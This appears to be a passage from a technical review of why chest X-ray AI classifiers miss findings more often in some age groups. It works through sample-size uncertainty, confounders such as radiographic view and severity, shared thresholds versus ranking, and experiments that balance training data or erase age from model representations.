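lowest plausible miss rate = 0.025^(1/n)

| Images, all missed | Measured miss rate | Lowest plausible true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 48% |
| 14 | 100% | 77% |
| 38 | 100% | 91% |

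The same formula can give an upper limit on the miss rate for a group in which the model missed nothing. With no misses in 38 images, the true miss rate could be as high as 9%. If the estimates of 14 and 38 images are right, the true gap for tracheostomy tubes is probably at least 68 points (77 minus 9), whichever group the model failed on. With only 5 young images, the gap could be as low as 39 points.

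These estimates are probably less certain than this, because the images are not independent. Bustos and colleagues report that the 39,039 hand-labelled images come from 24,491 patients. A front view and a side view taken together share one report and so have the same labels. One patient in the full dataset has 119 images, and people with a tracheostomy are likely to have many. If the 14 images of young patients came from only three people, the lowest plausible miss rate would be closer to 29% than to 77%.

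The estimate of 14 could also be wrong. Physicians labelled 25% of PadChest's reports by hand, but those reports cover only 9% of the studies that show a tube of any kind (945 of 10,776). The hand-labelled patients with tubes may therefore have a different age mix from the dataset as a whole. PadChest's files list each patient's year of birth, so anyone with the data could replace the estimate with a count.

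### Why the published intervals do not help

Yang and colleagues calculated their 95% intervals with a bootstrap. They drew images at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they had a new set of the same size. They repeated this 1,000 times and measured how much the result varied.

The bootstrap fails when every case in a group has the same outcome. If the model missed all 14 tubes in the young group, every young tube image the bootstrap draws is a miss, and the miss rate is 100% in all 1,000 sets. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, which looks like perfect certainty, and it would be the same whether the group had 2 images or 2,000.

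Another interval in the study is too narrow, for a different reason. The 24.1-point sex gap for multiple nodules has an interval from 22.5 to 26.0, but only 102 images had this finding. If half of them came from women, the interval for a gap of that size should extend at least 12 points in each direction. The published one extends less than 2. The PadChest intervals therefore cannot show how much of an age gap is due to chance.

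### The widest gap and the other 44

The tracheostomy gap is also the largest of 48, and the largest of many uncertain measurements is usually too large. Suppose the AI's true miss rate for every finding were 50% in young patients and 20% in older patients, a gap of 30 points. With 14 images from young patients and 38 from older patients for each finding, each measured gap would typically be off by about 15 points. The largest of 48 such gaps would average about 63 points, more than twice the true gap. A repeat of the study on new patients would probably find a smaller gap for tracheostomy tubes.

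Selection cannot explain why 45 of the 48 gaps exceeded 20 points. Suppose the model missed half the cases at every age, so there was no real gap, and every finding had only 100 images, the minimum for the comparison. About 9 images would come from young adults and 23 from people over 80. Chance would then produce a gap of more than 20 points for about 31% of findings, or 15 of the 48. For a finding with 1,000 images, the probability of such a gap is about 0.2%.

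Small samples make the result harder to explain without large real gaps. Chance narrows some measured gaps and widens others, so several findings with true gaps of 25 or 30 points should have shown gaps below 20, but only three of the 48 findings did. If every finding had the same true gap and a typical error of 15 points, that true gap would have to be about 43 points for 45 of the 48 measured gaps to exceed 20.

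Chance could still produce 45 wide gaps if nearly all 48 findings had only one image each from young adults. The measured miss rate in that group would then be 0% or 100% for each of those findings, and the gap would exceed 20 points unless the other group's rate was within 20 points of the same extreme. The same few young patients could also appear under many findings, which would make the 48 gaps less independent than these calculations assume. Neither possibility seems likely to account for most of the 45 wide gaps.

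### The patients over 80 in the NIH data

Chance is a better explanation for the reversal in the NIH data, where patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point to the test set's 37 No Finding images from this group, but their formula calculates the underdiagnosis rate from images without that label. Patients over 80 supply 1.01% of the NIH images, which would be about 64 of the 6,373 in the test set. Subtracting the 37 leaves about 27 images of ill patients from which to calculate the rate.

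If the classifier wrongly cleared 8 of those 27, the measured rate would be 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 50%. Old patients could therefore have the highest measured rate even if the classifier were no worse for them.

The other datasets have far more images of the youngest and oldest patients. The table gives the estimated number in each test set, based on the age shares that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report.

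| Test set | 0–20 | 20–40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 800 | 7,100 | 2,500 |
| CheXpert | 190 | 2,900 | 3,600 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 390 | 1,700 | 64 |

The most underdiagnosed age groups are 0 to 20 in MIMIC-CXR and 20 to 40 in CheXpert. Even without the images labelled No Finding, both groups are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain much of their disadvantage.

The study's confidence intervals don't show how much of the gap could come from small samples, because they reflect only the variation between five training runs, not between samples of patients. The researchers excluded groups with 15 or fewer members, but a group of 16 could still be included. If the classifier wrongly cleared half of those 16 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

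### What confounding means for an age gap

A confounder is a characteristic that differs between the groups and also affects the result. Mukherjee and colleagues raised this objection in the title of the second critical letter about the 2021 study. They work at the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital that supplied the NIH images.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already tried to keep age differences from distorting one comparison. In MIMIC-CXR, they left out patients with Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

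Researchers studying an age gap can match young and old patients on other traits, such as how ill they are, but matching changes what the comparison measures. A matched comparison shows whether the classifier would treat two similar patients differently because of their age, while an unmatched one shows whether it misses more disease in the young patients who actually come to the hospital. If young patients' effusions are usually smaller, matching on size could remove the gap, but the classifier would still miss a larger share of effusions in the hospital's young patients.

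### Standing and bedside views

A patient's position during the X-ray is one plausible confounder. Bustos and colleagues describe two common procedures. Patients who can stand usually have one image taken with the X-rays passing from back to front and another from the side. For patients who cannot stand, staff bring a mobile machine to the bed and take the image from front to back, with the patient sitting up or lying down. PadChest has about 96,000 back-to-front images and 19,500 front-to-back ones.

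The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in a front-to-back image it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on too few of these images may label the heart as enlarged when only the view has changed. Fluid around the lung also looks different when the patient is lying down, because it spreads out and makes one side of the chest look hazy instead of sinking to the bottom and forming a curved upper edge, as it does when the patient is standing.

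If more old patients than young ones are too ill to stand, these effects would cause more false alarms for enlarged hearts and more missed effusions among the old. That could contribute to some age gaps, but not to a gap where the classifier misses more effusions in the young.

The view could put young patients at a disadvantage in two other ways. First, side views make up 31% of PadChest and come mostly from people who can stand. If a model detects a finding less well from the side, the group with more side views will have a higher miss rate. Second, a model may use the setting as a clue. Bustos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which networks trained to detect pneumonia could identify the hospital system and department an image came from, and adjusted their predictions to how common pneumonia was in each hospital system.

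Suppose a classifier has learned that patients X-rayed at the bedside are usually sicker than those X-rayed standing. Suppose also that it misses 10% of effusions in the bedside group and 40% in the standing group, regardless of age.

| | Young patients with an effusion | Old patients with an effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Imaged standing | 80% | 30% |
| Imaged in bed | 20% | 70% |
| Overall miss rate | 34% | 19% |

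The classifier has a 15-point age gap, even though its miss rate within each view is the same for young and old patients. The gap is the difference between the age groups in the share imaged standing (50 points) multiplied by the difference in miss rate between the views (30 points). Such a gap cannot exceed the difference in miss rate between the views. Differences in view could therefore produce a 20-point age gap only if the view had a very large effect on the classifier and the two age groups differed greatly in how they were imaged.

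Age gaps can occur without side views. Yang and colleagues report that the disparities persisted in the NIH and VinDr-CXR datasets, whose images are all frontal. But frontal images include both standing and bedside ones, so differences between those two could still contribute to the gap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets mix views and vary in image quality, and that it is unclear how this affects their results. PadChest's files identify the view of each image, so researchers could measure the age gap separately for standing and bedside patients.

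### Devices, severity and other illnesses

Tubes, catheters and pacemakers are easy to see on a radiograph and often indicate that a patient is already receiving treatment. A chest drain removes air or fluid from around the lung. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the air or fluid, and will then do well on treated patients but badly on untreated ones. Bustos and colleagues list such devices among the confounders that models learn to use. Yang and colleagues suggest that CheXzero's encoding of support devices, along with demographics, might cause its underdiagnosis. If more of the ill old patients have devices, the classifier will miss fewer of them.

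Correcting for devices is difficult because the labels are incomplete. Radiologists do not always mention a pacemaker or catheter, and Bustos and colleagues say that whether they do depends on the clinical context, the department that requested the image and the radiologist's workload.

Severity is harder still to correct for, because PadChest's labels do not include it. A thin layer of fluid and a chest half full of it are both labelled pleural effusion. In the model of two bell curves used earlier for prevalence, suppose that scores are centred on 1 for patients with a mild effusion and on 3 for those with a severe one. At a shared cut-off of 1.42, a classifier misses 66% of the mild cases and 6% of the severe ones. If 60% of effusions are mild in young patients and 40% are mild in old patients, the miss rates are 42% for the young and 30% for the old. The difference in severity produces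 this 12-point gap without any difference in prevalence or any encoding of age.

Having several illnesses at once affects the No Finding label most. Suppose a classifier detects each disease 70% of the time, independently of the others, and clears a patient only if it detects nothing. It wrongly clears 30% of patients with one disease but only 3% of those with three. If 70% of ill young patients have one disease and the rest have three, and the proportions are reversed in the old, the underdiagnosis rates are 22% for the young and 11% for the old. Older patients often do have several illnesses, so this probably explains some of the underdiagnosis of young people under No Finding. It could not explain the gaps for individual findings in PadChest, where other illnesses could even make disease harder to detect in old patients, since scarring or an enlarged heart can hide a second problem.

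### Studies that balance the patients

Researchers have tested patient mix more thoroughly for sex and race than for age. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared a foundation model from Google with a conventional network on 38,240 CheXpert test images. As in their earlier work, they resampled the images to balance race, age and disease prevalence. They then set each classifier's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%.

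Differences between groups remained with classifiers built on the foundation model. The Youden index for No Finding was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average across groups, and the index for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The conventional network had much smaller differences on the same images. Patient mix alone cannot explain why two models differ on the same patients, so the choice of model must also matter. But the team did not compare age groups or balance views, devices or severity.

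When Glocker and colleagues swapped the training data in an earlier study, the differences by race and sex barely changed, which suggests a larger role for patient mix. Both results can be true if some patients are harder for every model and some models do worse than others on those patients.

A competition to grade the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia came closer to holding the radiographic view fixed. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* tested the best model from each of nine teams on 814 patients, all imaged with portable machines. Radiologists had scored each image from 0 to 24. The winning model agreed with the radiologists about equally well across sex, age, race and ethnicity, but the other eight each had at least one significant difference between groups, so using a single type of machine did not remove every disparity. With so many comparisons, some of the differences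 may be due to chance.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examines the possible causes more directly. It tests whether models' errors vary with the X-ray view and the severity of disease, and whether their performance varies with age and with other illnesses visible in the image. But it tests patient characteristics one at a time. If errors vary with both age and other illnesses, such tests cannot show whether age would still matter among patients with the same illnesses. Researchers would have to analyse the characteristics together to find out.

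Radiologists who read the same 666 CheXpert images as the model had a smaller age gap, which suggests that the model's gap is not fully explained by disease being harder to see in young patients. Patient mix could still explain the rest if it affects a model more than a radiologist, for example because the model relies on devices or the type of view.

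## Whether the groups differ in ranking or only at the threshold

If a shared threshold were the only cause of the age gap, AUROC would be the same in every age group. If the classifier were also worse at distinguishing ill from healthy patients at some ages, AUROC would differ between groups.

Fairly small differences in AUROC can change the miss rate substantially. In the earlier model of two bell curves, if each group's threshold gives a false-positive rate of 10%, lowering AUROC from 0.92 to 0.85 raises the miss rate from 24% to 43%. Ranking alone would produce an age gap of 20 percentage points in miss rate if AUROC differed by roughly 0.08 between the groups.

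### Race and sex

Lotfinia and colleagues made a large comparison of this kind. They froze nine public encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a representation, and trained a logistic regression classifier on top of each one for each of 13 findings, giving 117 models. Each model used a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive validation images.

For each model, the study measured the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among the patient groups. To estimate how large this difference would be by chance, it resampled the test patients 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together.

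Resampling patients instead of images makes spurious differences much less common. When the researchers shuffled race at random among patients, so that no real differences existed, tests that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in false-positive rate 52% of the time. Tests that resampled patients found one the expected 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues (2025) resampled images, which is another reason to think their intervals are too narrow.

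The table shows how many of the 117 models had a significant difference when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital.

| Patients grouped by | Difference in AUROC | Difference in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 114 |
| Sex | 0 | Over 100 |
| Age | 64 | 116 |
| Insurance type | 59 | 116 |

For race, the median difference was 12 false positives per 100 radiographs without the finding in MIMIC-CXR, and 6 in CheXpert. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most misses. A shared threshold produces this combination when one group's scores are lower overall. Earlier studies of single models found the same combination. Glocker and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88 for No Finding in White, Asian and Black patients in CheXpert. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found racial differences in specificity but not in AUROC for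 No Finding in MIMIC-CXR.

The race result does not prove that the models rank all races equally well. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC difference typically had to exceed 0.08 to count as significant, even before correction for multiple testing. A difference just below 0.08 could add almost 20 percentage points to one group's miss rate. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

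### Age

The models' performance differed between age groups in ranking as well as in error rates. When the researchers pooled all hospitals, the number of models with a significant AUROC difference by age rose from 64 to 101. No model showed a significant AUROC difference by sex within hospitals. Group size does not explain why age and sex gave different results, because the sex comparison had more patients in each group (about 18,000 women and 20,000 men, against 5,000 people aged 80 or older).

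Age may also explain the AUROC differences between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or older accounted for 81% of the images from people with Medicare, but only about 30% of those from people with Medicaid or private insurance. When the researchers compared insurance groups within the same age band, none of the differences remained significant, although differences are also harder to detect in these smaller groups.

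Lotfinia and colleagues did not report the AUROC for each age band, so their results do not show at which ages the models' ranking was worst. They also did not compare ages within the same radiographic view. Comparing insurance groups within views reduced the number of significant AUROC differences from 59 to 38, so some of the age differences may also come from how patients were positioned.

One result suggests that models miss findings more often in young patients. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model caught 70% of findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic or Latino patients, at a threshold intended to catch 80% overall.

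### Which ages are harder to rank

Zhang and colleagues found a low AUROC for No Finding in older MIMIC-CXR patients with every training method they tried, including a separate model for each age group. A shortage of older patients in the training data is unlikely to be the reason, because people over 80 supplied 13% of the images, compared with 15% from people aged 18 to 40.

Errors in the No Finding labels may partly explain the decline with age. But Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, found a similar decline in 39,809 test images from a German hospital, where radiologists had labelled every image by hand. They averaged AUROC over eight labels, including an enlarged heart and fluid around each lung.

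Results on the NIH data show the opposite. *CLARiTy* (2025), which describes a new classifier, reports AUROC by age for the dataset's official test set of 25,595 images.

| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues: age | AUROC | *CLARiTy*: age | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.916 | Under 40 | 0.749 |
| 30–59 | 0.910 | 40–59 | 0.805 |
| 60–69 | 0.897 | 60–74 | 0.795 |
| 70–79 | 0.887 | 75 and over | 0.798 |
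| 80 and over | 0.882 | | |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the AUROCs in the German dataset would correspond to miss rates of about 25% for the youngest patients and 35% for the oldest. In the NIH dataset, they would correspond to about 63% for patients under 40 and 53% for those aged 40 to 59. Differences in ranking could therefore add around 10 percentage points to an age gap, but the model would miss more findings in older patients in the German dataset and in younger patients in the NIH dataset. These conversions are rough because each AUROC is an average over several findings.

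Faulty labels could explain part of the reversal. They lower measured AUROC most where a finding is rare, and several of the diseases are rarer in patients under 40. The *CLARiTy* comparison was also not designed to test differences between age groups, and its oldest group has only 550 images.

The amount of training data does not explain the German pattern either. Patients under 30 supplied less than 3% of the training images but had the highest AUROC. In three other datasets, however, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports the highest AUROC for people aged 40 to 64. Those images were all taken from back to front, so a mix of views cannot have caused the differences.

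Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that older patients are harder to rank because they have more illnesses at once and find it harder to cooperate during imaging. One example is a 76-year-old whose pacemaker covers part of the left lung. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, which studied a harder task, also found worse ranking in older people. Its model distinguished two types of heart failure with an AUROC of 0.73 in patients up to 65 and 0.56 in those aged 65 to 80, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

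Patient mix can lower AUROC without age playing a direct part. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used clinical information to sort patients by how likely they were to have a finding. AUROC for atelectasis was 0.83 in the quarter of patients least likely to have it and 0.74 in the quarter most likely. For fluid in the lungs (oedema), it fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Many findings are more common in old patients, so their AUROC would probably be lower even if the model took no account of age.

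### How old patients can rank worse while young patients are missed more

In MIMIC-CXR, AUROC was lower in older patients, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the most underdiagnosis in young patients. Both findings can be true because AUROC and the miss rate at a shared threshold measure different things.

Zhang and colleagues report that 63% of MIMIC-CXR images from patients aged 18 to 40 were labeled No Finding, compared with 23% of those from patients over 80. Counting the rest as ill gives a prevalence of 37% in the younger group and 77% in the older group. The table applies the two-bell-curve model to these figures, with the same 50% threshold for both groups. In the last column, the curves for old patients are 1.5 apart instead of 2, to represent worse ranking.

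| | Young | Old, equal ranking | Old, worse ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are ill | 37% | 77% | 77% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Ill patients called healthy | 23% | 5% | 6% |
| Healthy patients called ill | 10% | 35% | 52% |

Worse ranking barely changes underdiagnosis in old patients but greatly increases overdiagnosis. When the image provides weaker evidence, the classifier relies more on prevalence. Most old patients in this dataset are ill, so it labels more old patients as ill, whether or not they have disease.

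Giving old patients a separate threshold, with the same 10% false-positive rate as the young, would reverse the gap. The classifier would then call 41% of ill old patients healthy, compared with 23% of ill young patients. In this example, the shared threshold puts ill young patients at a disadvantage, even though the classifier ranks old patients less accurately.

A model that detects narrowed airways from chest radiographs had a similar pattern of errors. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* reports that the model's sensitivity was 46 percentage points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at ages 65 to 74, while its specificity was significantly higher. The condition was less common in the younger group.

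The *CLARiTy* results also suggest that scores shift with age. The AUROC for all patients together was 0.808, higher than in any of the four age groups. This can happen because the overall figure also compares patients of different ages. If a model gives old patients higher scores and they are more often ill, it can easily rank an ill old patient above a healthy young one. In the first worked example, AUROC was 0.92 within each age group but would be 0.94 for both groups together. For sex, the overall figure in *CLARiTy* lies between those for men and women, which gives no sign of a similar shift.

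AUROC within a group cannot detect such a shift. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of adapting the foundation model RAD-DINO to eight findings. They compared patients by race, sex and radiographic view, but not by age. The version that encoded race least strongly had the largest differences in AUROC. Stronger encoding therefore did not go with less equal ranking, but these AUROC results can't rule out that it goes with less equal miss rates.

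### Changing only the thresholds

Pham and colleagues first trained a model with asymmetric loss, a training objective for data in which positives are rare. They then gave extra weight to combinations of finding and patient group with few examples. Finally, they kept the weighted model's scores and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. The table gives the miss rate in the worst-served age group at each stage.

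| | VinDr-CXR | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82% | 95% |
| Asymmetric loss | 55% | 98% |
| Asymmetric loss with group weights | 63% | 98% |
| Same scores, new thresholds | 13% | 87% |

On VinDr-CXR, the miss rate fell by 69 points, and the new thresholds alone accounted for 50 of them. The group weights may not have helped, since the miss rate was lower without them. That difference could easily be due to chance. On MIMIC-CXR, the entire improvement came from the new thresholds.

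The new thresholds also greatly increased false alarms. The VinDr-CXR test set had fewer than 4 positive cases of rare findings per 100 images, so at least 35 of the 39 flags per 100 images were wrong. The new rule required at least 5% of the flags for a finding to be correct on the validation images. Raising this minimum to 10% reduced the flags to 18 per 100 images, while the overall miss rate for rare findings rose only from 27% to 31%.

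The 13% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 50%. It is also lower than the 27% miss rate for all patients. The worst-served group can't do better than the average, so the researchers must have used different patients for the two rates or averaged them differently. Most of the test images have no recorded age. If rare findings were equally common in images with and without a recorded age, only about 17 of the 56 rare cases would have a known age.

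These results do not show that the model ranks every age equally well, because lowering a threshold reduces misses even in a group that the model ranks badly. The experiment also applied the same new thresholds to all ages instead of testing separate ones for each age group. On MIMIC-CXR, the model still missed 87% of rare findings in the worst-served age group when allowed up to 19 false alarms for each correct flag, so it also ranked rare findings poorly.

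### What a decisive test would need

A better test would compare age groups within one hospital and one radiographic view, using labels from radiologists who looked at the images. It would measure AUROC separately for each finding, because an average can hide differences in opposite directions. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

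Such a test would need many more young patients than PadChest has for most of the findings. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.92 at both ages and researchers want to rule out a difference of more than 0.03. Under the two-bell-curve model, a 90% chance of success would require about 400 patients with the finding in each age group, and many more without it.

MIMIC-CXR may have enough cases of some findings. Based on Zhang and colleagues' figures, it has roughly 2,000 images labelled with pneumothorax from patients aged 18 to 40 and 1,500 from patients over 80. There are fewer patients than images because many patients have several. Radiologists would also have to check the automatic labels.

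Researchers could measure each age group's miss rate twice, first with one shared threshold and then with separate thresholds that give every group the same false-positive rate. Any gap that remained in the second measurement would come from differences in ranking, and the change in the gap between the two measurements would show the effect of the shared threshold. This comparison would not settle whether hospitals should use separate thresholds by age.

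Pneumothorax also provides a check on the direction of the gap, because the label is more common in younger patients. In CheXpert, it applies to 12.5% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 and 5.0% of those from patients over 80. If scores follow prevalence, a shared threshold should miss more cases in the older group. At an AUROC of 0.92 and a threshold of 50%, the predicted miss rates are 49% for the younger group and 68% for the older group. If younger patients' images are harder to read, the classifier should miss more cases in the younger group, unless the effect of prevalence is larger.

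A reversal for pneumothorax would not show whether the model was using prevalence correctly or relying on age as a shortcut, because both would lower older patients' scores. Faulty labels could also contribute to the reversal, because pneumothorax is rarer in older patients. To separate these causes, researchers have to change the training data or correct the labels, then measure the gap again.

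## What happens to the gap when one suspected cause is changed

A few research teams have changed one suspected cause to see how the age gap responds. Brown and colleagues changed disease prevalence most directly, using pleural effusion in the NIH data. In the original training data, patients with an effusion were on average only three years older than those without one. The team strengthened this link between age and effusion in one copy of the data, removed it in another, and trained the same type of network on each.

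### Changing the link between age and disease

The researchers made the two copies by discarding images at random, with a probability that depended only on the patient's age and label. They dropped mainly older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one to make the biased copy, and did the reverse for the balanced copy until the average ages of patients with and without an effusion matched. They altered no images or labels, and about 10% of the images had the effusion label in every version.

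| Training data | Images | Mean age with effusion | Mean age without | AUROC | Disparity per decade of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65,394 | 51.3 | 48.2 | 0.882 | 12% |
| Age-biased | 55,634 | 55.8 | 44.6 | 0.901 | 49% |
| Age-balanced | 61,029 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.883 | 2% |

The last column measures a trend across all ages instead of a difference between two groups. One logistic regression estimates how the chance of a "yes" changes with age among patients who have an effusion, and another does the same for patients who don't. If s is the average size of the two slopes, ignoring their signs, then:

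disparity per decade = e^(10s) − 1

This is a change in odds, not in the percentage of cases the classifier catches. Suppose a classifier catches half the effusions in 30-year-olds, and its odds of catching one rise with patient age at the rates in the table. In 80-year-olds, it would catch 63% after training on the original data, 88% on the biased data and 52% on the balanced data. The age gaps would be 13, 38 and 2 percentage points.

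Models trained on the biased data also had the highest AUROC, but only on test images with the same artificial link between age and effusion. They did worse on the other versions of the test data. Models trained on the balanced data ranked patients about as well as models trained on the original data and had a much smaller disparity.

Balancing left several other suspected causes in place. Because the researchers selected images only by age and label, the effusion patients of any given age still had the same mix of mild and severe cases, standing and bedside views, and wrong labels. The average slope still fell by about four fifths, which should not have happened if those factors had caused most of the disparity. This is good evidence that prevalence mattered most for effusion in the NIH data, although the original disparity was modest and results may differ at other hospitals.

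Balancing reduced the disparity much less for the broader label "Abnormal", the opposite of No Finding, than for atelectasis. The disparity for Abnormal fell only from 10.5% to 8.3% per decade, even though the average ages of the two classes differed by just 0.2 years after balancing. For atelectasis, it fell from 17% to 6%. Something other than prevalence probably causes most of the disparity for Abnormal. One possibility is the number and type of illnesses that patients have at different ages, which affects a general label more than a single finding.

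### Strengthening and weakening age encoding

Brown and colleagues also varied how much age information each network kept. They call the procedure shortcut testing:

1. They added a second set of output layers, which predicts the patient's age from the same representation that the effusion layer uses.
2. During training, each output sends corrections back to the shared network. The researchers multiplied the corrections from the age output by a factor between −0.1 and +0.1. A positive factor trains the network to keep more age information, and a factor of zero has no effect. A negative factor reverses the corrections, so the network learns a representation from which age is harder to predict.
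3. They trained networks with 25 different factors and five random starting points for each, giving 125 networks per dataset.
4. They probed each network for age and recorded the average error in years. A smaller error means stronger age encoding.
5. They excluded networks with an effusion AUROC below 0.8 and calculated the correlation between age error and age disparity across the rest.

If a network's disparity depends on its use of age, networks that predict age badly should treat ages more equally, so the correlation between age-prediction error and disparity should be negative. It was −0.22 with the original data, −0.67 with the biased data, and 0.12 with the balanced data, though the last was not statistically significant.

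The training data affected the gap even among networks that encoded age to a similar degree. Among networks whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade after training on the balanced data and 47% per decade after training on the biased data. Information about age helped to predict effusion only in the biased data.

Reversing the age corrections roughly halved the average slope in the biased data and slightly lowered AUROC. The disparity remained, perhaps because the networks kept some age information.

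The researchers checked the procedure on images of handwritten digits with an added red or green square. The network had to tell whether the digit was below five, and the researchers controlled how well the colour predicted the answer. When the colour and the answer were almost unrelated, the procedure wrongly reported a shortcut in 3 of 50 runs, about the expected rate. When they were strongly linked, it found the shortcut in all 50.

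The procedure can detect that a disparity depends on age encoding, but it does not measure how much of the disparity the encoding causes. The results also varied by label. In the original NIH data, the disparity for atelectasis did not depend on age encoding, and for the label Abnormal, networks that encoded age more strongly were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the networks may have used age too little for that label.

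A large disparity does not always depend on age encoding. In a separate test on skin photographs, patients with acne were an average of 18.6 years younger than those with other conditions. The model encoded age and was much less likely to detect acne in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on this disparity.

The experiments also do not show whether the networks used age as a shortcut or correctly accounted for prevalence, because older patients in the biased data were more likely to have an effusion.

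### Balancing ages without breaking the link

Training a network on equal numbers of young and old patients differs from what Brown and colleagues did, because the old patients can still be ill more often. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) tested this balancing by age alongside other training methods in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, and they report the same measure of disparity per decade.

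| Training method | Enlarged heart, MIMIC-CXR | Effusion, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.2% | 17.6% |
| Even spread of ages in each training batch | 30.9% | 12.3% |
| Training against age prediction | 21.7% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on errors that rise or fall with age | 17.7% | 7.5% |

For an enlarged heart, evening out the ages in the training data made almost no difference to the age gap, while training the network not to predict age reduced it by about a third. This fits the view that the link between age and disease matters more than the number of young patients. For effusion, however, the two methods worked about equally well, so the number of images at each age may matter for some findings.

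The penalty in the last row is the researchers' own method. After one pass through the training data, the network's errors changed almost linearly with age. They were smaller at older ages among patients with the finding and larger at older ages among patients without it. The penalty discourages both trends but lets the network keep other information about age. It had the best results and lowered AUROC by less than half a point, but because it acts directly on the unequal errors, it reveals little about what causes them.

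Kurian and colleagues also trained networks on mostly younger patients and tested them on mostly older ones. When the age mix differed most between training and testing, training against age prediction no longer helped with enlarged hearts. The disparity was 32.2%, compared with 32.3% for standard training. A method that removes age information for one mix of ages may therefore fail for another. All these networks were trained on automatic labels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the remaining disparity comes from label errors.

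### Erasing age from a finished representation

Retraining a network changes everything it learns, not only what it learns about age. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari instead kept two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, frozen and edited their representations of CheXpert images. They removed age group, sex and race together using LEACE, a formula that removes the parts of a representation from which a linear classifier could predict chosen characteristics. They then trained new prediction layers on the edited representations and compared them with layers trained on the originals.

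The images, labels, foundation models and rule for choosing thresholds stayed the same. The table gives the percentage-point difference in underdiagnosis under No Finding between each age group and patients aged 60 to 80, the largest group.

| Age group | BiomedCLIP, before | After | RAD-DINO, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | +16.7 | +5.4 | +13.6 | +10.1 |
| 40–60 | +8.6 | +3.5 | +6.9 | +5.1 |
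| 80 and over | −2.7 | +3.5 | – | – |

The gap on BiomedCLIP between patients under 40 and those aged 80 or over fell from 19.4 points to 1.9. Before the erasure, the oldest patients were underdiagnosed slightly less often than those aged 60 to 80, and afterwards slightly more often. This is expected from the prevalence example, because a classifier that cannot recognise age misses fewer ill young patients and more ill old ones. However, the results give only differences between groups, so they do not show how much each group's underdiagnosis rate changed.

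The erasure removed nearly all the age information that a linear probe could detect, but some nonlinear information remained. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.44 for BiomedCLIP and from 0.87 to 0.51 for RAD-DINO. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.56 for BiomedCLIP and 0.69 for RAD-DINO, and the new prediction layers could also use nonlinear information. RAD-DINO kept more age information and more of its gap, as expected if the remaining information contributed to the gap, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

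Removing age, sex and race together lowered average AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. Askari and Golnari did not remove age alone, so part of the change could come from removing sex or race. They also calculated the erasure using the test patients, so the experiment can test causes but does not provide a ready-made correction. They repeated it with only three random splits and starting points, and did not try it on the NIH data, where the age pattern differed.

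Kim and colleagues seem to contradict this result, since removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation from MIMIC-CXR representations did not narrow the differences in AUROC between age groups. On average, the differences widened by 0.0003, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction much larger than 0.001. The average difference fell from 0.018 to 0.006 for effusion but rose from 0.031 to 0.038 for atelectasis.

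The two results are compatible because a uniform shift in young patients' scores changes how many fall below the threshold but not their AUROC. Kim and colleagues found larger differences at a threshold than in AUROC, with specificity gaps of 14 to 17 points by age and race. They did not report whether the erasure reduced the specificity gaps.

### Naming the patient's age in the prompt

Yang and colleagues supplied demographic information to CheXzero instead of removing it. They added the patient's group to both sentences that the model compares with the image, as in "The age over 80 patient has cardiomegaly". They did not change the model's weights or the images.

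Demographic bias fell for lung opacity and No Finding, but not for pneumonia. The researchers describe the results for age, sex and race together and give no figure for age in the text, so it is unclear how much the age gap shrank, if at all.

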